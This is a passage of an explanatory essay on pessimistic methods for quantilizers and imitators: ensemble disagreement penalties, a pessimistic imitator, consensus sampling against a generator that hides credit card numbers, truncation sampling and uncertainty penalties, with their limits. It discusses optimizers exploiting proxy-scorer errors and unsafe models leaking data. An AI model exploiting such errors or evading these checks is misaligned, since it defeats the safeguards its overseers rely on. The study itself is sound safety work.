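A quantilizer goes wrong when the imitator gives a harmful plan too high a probability. The bakery owner usually can't tell which plans those are, but she may be able to tell where the imitator is unsure. *Pessimism* means acting on a low estimate of a value or a probability when the data leave it uncertain. MOPO, for example, subtracted a penalty from rewards that its world model couldn't predict confidently. Pessimism lets the imitator learn from all the demonstrations, unlike filtering them before cloning. The owner can lower a doubtful plan's score or its probability, and the two give quite different protection.

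### Lowering the score where imitators disagree

Suppose the owner trains five imitators, each on a different sample of the adviser's plans. Where the demonstrations settle how often he would write a plan, the five should roughly agree. She then ranks plans by

U(a) − λD(a)

where D(a) is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the five probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Logarithms measure disagreement by ratio, so 5% against 0.01% counts for far more than 50% against 46%.

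| Plan | Projected profit (U) | Probability under each imitator | Disagreement (D) | U − 100D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shop as it is | 40 | 46%, 48%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.03 | 37 |
| Add a lunch menu | 60 | 29%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.01 | 59 |
| Supply local cafés | 80 | 15%, 14%, 16%, 15%, 15% | 0.04 | 76 |
| Bake through the night | 120 | 4%, 5%, 3%, 4%, 4% | 0.16 | 104 |
| Lease five more shops | 150 | 1%, 3%, 1%, 0.5%, 1% | 0.58 | 92 |
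| Sell prepaid subscriptions | 300 | 5%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 2.49 | 51 |

If the owner averages the five imitators and applies no penalty, a 0.1-quantilizer picks the subscriptions 10% of the time, and its average hidden cost is about 119. With the penalty at λ = 100, the subscriptions rank below the cafés, so the quantilizer never picks them. The average hidden cost falls to about 18, close to the 15 she would get from the adviser himself.

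At λ = 80, however, the quantilizer picks the subscriptions as often as before, because they drop only to third place, which is still in the top tenth. They leave it only when λ passes 90. If the spreadsheet had projected a profit of 1,000 instead of 300, λ would have to pass about 376. A penalty that large would move the five new shops, which the adviser does sometimes propose, to the bottom of the ranking. The penalty has to outweigh the plan's projected profit, and a mistaken projection can be arbitrarily large.

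### Lowering the probability instead

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the remedy for the problem they found with Bayesian ones. Instead of averaging over models of the human, it takes the lowest prediction among the plausible ones:

γ_low(a) = the smallest ν(a) among plausible models ν

It ranks the models by current weight, highest first. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it. Suppose five models have weights of 60%, 30%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and α is 0.05. The third model qualifies because 9% is more than a twentieth of 99%, but the fourth doesn't because 0.9% is less than a twentieth of 99.9%.

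If one of the models is exactly right about the human, and α is less than δ times that model's prior weight, then the true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, γ_low never exceeds the human's own probability for any action. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 4 follows quickly:

1. Since γ_low(a) ≤ γ(a), any policy π has π(a)/γ_low(a) ≥ π(a)/γ(a).
2. Averaging the logarithms of both sides over the policy's actions gives KL(π‖γ_low) ≥ KL(π‖γ).
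3. An agent that stays within b nats of the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within b nats of the human.

The same idea gives a bound for quantilizers. The low probabilities add up to a total, m, which is usually less than 1 because the plausible models disagree.

1. Divide each low probability by m, so that they sum to one, and quantilize the result.
2. The quantilizer picks action a with probability Q(a) ≤ γ_low(a)/(qm), which is at most γ(a)/(qm).
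3. Multiplying by the hidden cost and adding up, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/(qm) times the *human's* average.

With q = 0.1 and m = 0.6, the limit is 16.7 times the adviser's average, compared with 10 times for a perfect imitator. But the limit again depends on the adviser's record, which it didn't with an ordinary imitator. The owner can restore the tenfold limit by keeping the top sixth instead of the top tenth, since 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1. If m is 0.1, she can get the tenfold limit only by not selecting at all.

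This bound does not depend on the size of a mistaken profit projection. Non-human actions are also excluded, because γ_low is zero wherever γ is zero.

The minimum also deals with Cohen and colleagues' new-event problem, but it can leave the imitator unable to choose any plan. When a supplier first offers unlimited credit, a single plausible model that predicts a refusal is enough to rule out chasing profit. But the models that predict profit-chasing may be plausible too. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20 million, which is low enough to include a model with a millionth of the leading model's weight. The profit-chasing models give the adviser's ordinary plans no probability, so with profit-chasing already ruled out, the minimum is zero for every plan.

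In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the probabilities the imitator assigns to actions can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the human to decide. In a simulated travel agency, it asked about 490 times in 32,768 steps and lost no clients.

That example had about half a million simple models to track. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the minimum for anything like a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one. But they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the main explanations of the data.

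### Sampling what several imitators share

An ensemble of the bakery's five imitators can give each plan the lowest of their five probabilities. These lowest probabilities sum to 0.925. A 0.1-quantilizer of the result picks the subscriptions about 0.1% of the time. Its average hidden cost is 11, and its average profit is 97, compared with 103 for the adviser. The ensemble reduces the error a hundredfold, but it still gives the subscriptions a probability of 0.01%, which isn't a true lower bound because the adviser's probability is zero.

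Copyright researchers use the same construction. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) splits the training data in two, trains a model on each half, and combines the models by taking the smaller probability for each output and rescaling. If each protected work appears in only one half, one of the models was trained without it. The combined model is then at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely to reproduce the work as that model is, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. 1 − TV is the sum of the smaller probabilities, so this is the 1/m factor again. In one example, each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise agree, so the combined model never outputs either text.

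Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a practical way to draw from such a combination of k models when at least s of them are safe but nobody knows which:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest figures divided by the average of all k.
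4. If it fails, try again, and after R failures give no answer.

The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With s = 1, the accepted outputs follow the rescaled minimum. If the first bakery imitator proposed the subscriptions, the procedure would accept them about 1% of the time, because the lowest probability any imitator gives them is 0.01% and the average is 1%.

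They tested the procedure with s = 2 on three image generators, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a generator at random would leak a number a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, the procedure never leaked one. It failed to answer 37% of the time when allowed one attempt, and never when allowed four. The two generators that hid nothing were the same model sampled twice. Separately trained models would agree less, so the procedure would fail to answer more often.

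Requiring the imitators to agree is a serious problem for long outputs. Suppose the owner takes the minimum word by word, and 99% of the probability remains at each word. Over a 500-word plan, m is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. At q = 0.1, the 1/(qm) limit is then about 1,500 times the adviser's average, which is too loose to give much protection. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with length. They expect more overlap for tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision. The owner might do better to have the imitators choose from a short list of plan types than agree on the wording of whole plans.

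### Dropping unlikely words

A cheaper method uses one imitator and discards whatever it considers very unlikely. *η-sampling*, from Hewitt and colleagues, does this at each word. It keeps a word only if its probability is above

η = min(τ, √τ · e⁻ʰ)

where τ is a fixed cutoff, typically around 0.0009, and h is the entropy of the model's next-word distribution, which measures how spread out it is. When the model is choosing among 2,000 equally likely words, each has a probability of 0.05%, and a fixed cutoff of 0.09% would remove them all. The second term lowers the threshold to 0.0015%, so they all survive.

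If a model's errors are spread almost evenly over its vocabulary, as in Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing account, the method should work very well. Even if 20% of the probability were error, each of 50,000 words would receive only 0.0004% of the total probability, far below the usual cutoff. Hewitt and colleagues prove that no word the true distribution rules out can pass the cutoff if the settings are right and the true entropy is used in place of the model's, but in practice the settings are guesses.

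Top-p sampling is a common method that keeps the most likely words until they cover a set share of the probability, such as 95%. In a comparison of η-sampling with top-p, people judged which of two endings more plausibly belonged to the same document as a given opening. They preferred η-sampling 53% of the time and top-p 40%. When the prompt contained a phrase repeated several times, GPT-2 large kept repeating itself 26% of the time with η-sampling and 47% with top-p.

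This evidence concerns ordinary text, with no selection afterwards. For a quantilizer, truncation should remove the garbled drafts, which selection by a good score would mostly reject anyway. It wouldn't remove the prepaid subscriptions, because if the imitator begins a sentence about them 1% of the time, that probability is well above the cutoff, and each later word is likely given the ones before it. Truncation also doesn't produce a lower bound, because removing some words raises the probability of the rest.

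### Penalising an unsure decoder

In molecule design, the search often chose codes that the decoder couldn't turn into sensible molecules. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, measure how unsure the decoder is about each code. They run it many times with random parts of the network switched off, which gives a family of slightly different decoders, and calculate how much these disagree about which molecule the code z stands for. Calling this M(z), the search can maximise

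score − αM(z)

or refuse any code whose M is above a threshold, such as the 99th percentile for the training data. Their main experiments use the threshold.

The table shows results for a decoder that builds molecules as graphs. The quality filters, which chemists designed, reject molecules that are unstable, reactive or hard to make.

| Search | Average score of the top ten | Top ten that pass the filters | Average score after filtering |
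|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 17.0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Avoids codes that are rare under the autoencoder | 2.5 | 82% | 2.0 |
| Avoids codes that the decoder is unsure about | 6.0 | 89% | 5.3 |

The highest single score fell from 23.7 to 8.4, but nearly everything the restriction removed was worthless. Avoiding uncertain codes worked better than avoiding rare ones, which suggests that some rare codes decode well.

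With a decoder that writes molecules as text, the restriction raised the share of valid molecules in the widest search from 1% to 5%, and the best score from 10.3 to 27.6. But that score is a version of the one that Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato admitted was faulty. Here too, a more reliable decoder helped the search optimise a bad target, because penalising the imitator's uncertainty does not correct proxy error.

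### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to best-of-N in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network, P, to reproduce the internal activations, T, of the reward model on typical answers. On unusual answers its predictions should be worse, so they rank candidates by

reward − λ‖P − T‖²

which subtracts the squared prediction error. They trained P on answers to GSM8K's training problems and used it on all three sets of questions. The table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

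| Questions | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every set. On the two harder sets, though, it worked best when the reward model's score was given no weight and the method simply chose the most familiar-looking answer. This protects well against a bad scorer, but it hardly selects for quality. Some of the benefit also comes from demoting answers that ignore the required format. In one case, a long wrong answer that did so fell from first place out of 1,000 to 996th.

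What counts as familiar depends on P's training data, which for Yu and colleagues was the language model's own answers. If the bakery owner did the same with 10,000 of her imitator's drafts, about 100 would propose the prepaid subscriptions, and P would learn to treat such proposals as familiar. This penalty therefore protects against the scorer's errors on unusual drafts but does little about errors that the imitator makes regularly. Training P on the adviser's own plans would suit the problem better, if he has written enough of them.

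### When the imitators agree on a mistake

All the ensemble methods rely on errors differing from one imitator to the next. The adviser's plans never mention the ovens' capacity, so five imitators trained on those plans may all propose the subscriptions 1% of the time. The disagreement is then zero, the minimum is still 1%, and consensus sampling accepts the plan every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models produce unsafe outputs, their procedure will too.

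One way to make the imitators more different is to split the data between them, as in the copyright work. This removes errors that come from particular demonstrations, such as a typing mistake in one plan, but not errors that come from something missing from all the demonstrations. Using models from different companies may also help, though less if they are all among the strongest, since those tend to share errors.

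Taking the minimum across the five imitators is useful even if it removes only some of their errors. If they share 30% of their error mass and the minimum removes the rest, an error mass of 1% becomes 0.3%, and the owner can select about three times as strictly for the same risk. But because the imitators still share some errors, their agreement on an action doesn't prove that it is right.

### Confidence where there is no data

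An imitator's predicted uncertainty may also be lowest where it has seen the fewest demonstrations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied agents that learn by trial and error while a KL penalty keeps them near a cloned policy. The clone predicts a bell curve of actions for each situation. Rudner and colleagues found that this curve was narrow near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to a point away from them, where it should have been wider. Maximum likelihood training rewards a network for fitting the demonstrations and does nothing to keep its predictions broad elsewhere.

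They tested how much this matters using 25 demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door. Every version of the clone predicted the same average action, so only the width of the curve differed. When the width came from neural networks, including ensembles and networks with random parts switched off, the agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. When it came from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, they succeeded nearly every time. Setting a minimum width for the networks' curves wasn't enough to fix the problem.

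In these experiments, the collapse did harm by tying the agent to poor actions. In an unfamiliar situation, a quantilizer's candidates would all be nearly the same action, quite possibly one the human would never take. A penalty based on the width of the curve would also be smallest in such situations. Disagreement between separately trained clones is a better signal than the width of one clone's curve, but Rudner and colleagues found that ensembles only partly prevent the collapse.

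The Gaussian process works for small problems. With 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. It is much less clear how to use one for whole business plans. The collapse also doesn't always ruin the result. On a simulated running robot with 15 demonstrations, ensembles did nearly as well as the Gaussian process.

### Selecting for errors in the penalty

The penalised score U − λD also has errors, so selecting strongly on it favours plans whose uncertainty it underestimates, another case of the winner's curse. Lu, Ball and colleagues saw signs of this in MOPO's penalty on the running robot.

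How well the penalty works depends heavily on how uncertainty is estimated. Notin and colleagues also tried a simpler measure that treats each character of a molecule's text as independent. In a medium-width search, it produced 2% valid molecules, compared with 11% for their main measure and 1% for no penalty. Yu and colleagues found that the networks that reproduced the reward model's activations most accurately gave slightly worse selections. These networks also predicted unusual answers well, so tuning for accuracy would weaken the penalty.

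A quantilizer can exploit such errors only to a limited extent. Suppose the imitator has an error mass of 1% and the penalty catches 99% of it, leaving 0.01%. The table shows how often the quantilizer picks one of the remaining errors if they always score highest.

| Fraction kept (q) | No penalty | Penalty that catches 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% |
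| 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

With the penalty, a quantilizer can be a hundred times as strict for the same risk. An unrestricted optimizer doesn't benefit nearly as much, because it can still find the errors that the penalty missed. So a mediocre uncertainty estimate that is useless for an optimizer may still be good enough for a quantilizer.

The 99% figure is doubtful because the owner would have to measure it on errors she can recognise, and the penalty may well miss a larger share of the ones she can't.

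### Losing good rare actions

Pessimism penalises rare good ideas along with rare mistakes, as in the earlier example of a hundred tied plans. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation as inherent, since the only model to give a brilliant answer might also be the malicious one. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation could stop a model from mentioning topics and names that are already rare.

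The penalty falls heavily on rare plans. Suppose, for example, that the owner has 1,000 of the adviser's plans and uses a 95% lower confidence limit for each plan's frequency.

| Times the plan appears | Observed frequency | Lower limit | Share of the observed frequency that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 47% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.54% | 54% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 5% |

A 0.001-quantilizer is meant to choose plans that the adviser writes roughly one time in a thousand, and pessimism removes 95% of those plans' probability. Pessimism removes more of what the owner was selecting for as the selection gets stricter.

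This loss reduces her profit but not her safety, which is usually better than the reverse. It can also be small. In Notin and colleagues' graph experiment, the molecules that passed the filters scored much higher with the restriction than without it, and Yu and colleagues' best accuracy on GSM8K at any N rose from 79.3% to 82.6%. In both cases, most of the unusual candidates were bad. The owner would lose more if her adviser's occasional bold plans were his best work. She could then ask him for more examples of bold plans, because going from one example to ten raises the lower limit about a hundredfold, while another 500 routine plans would hardly change it.
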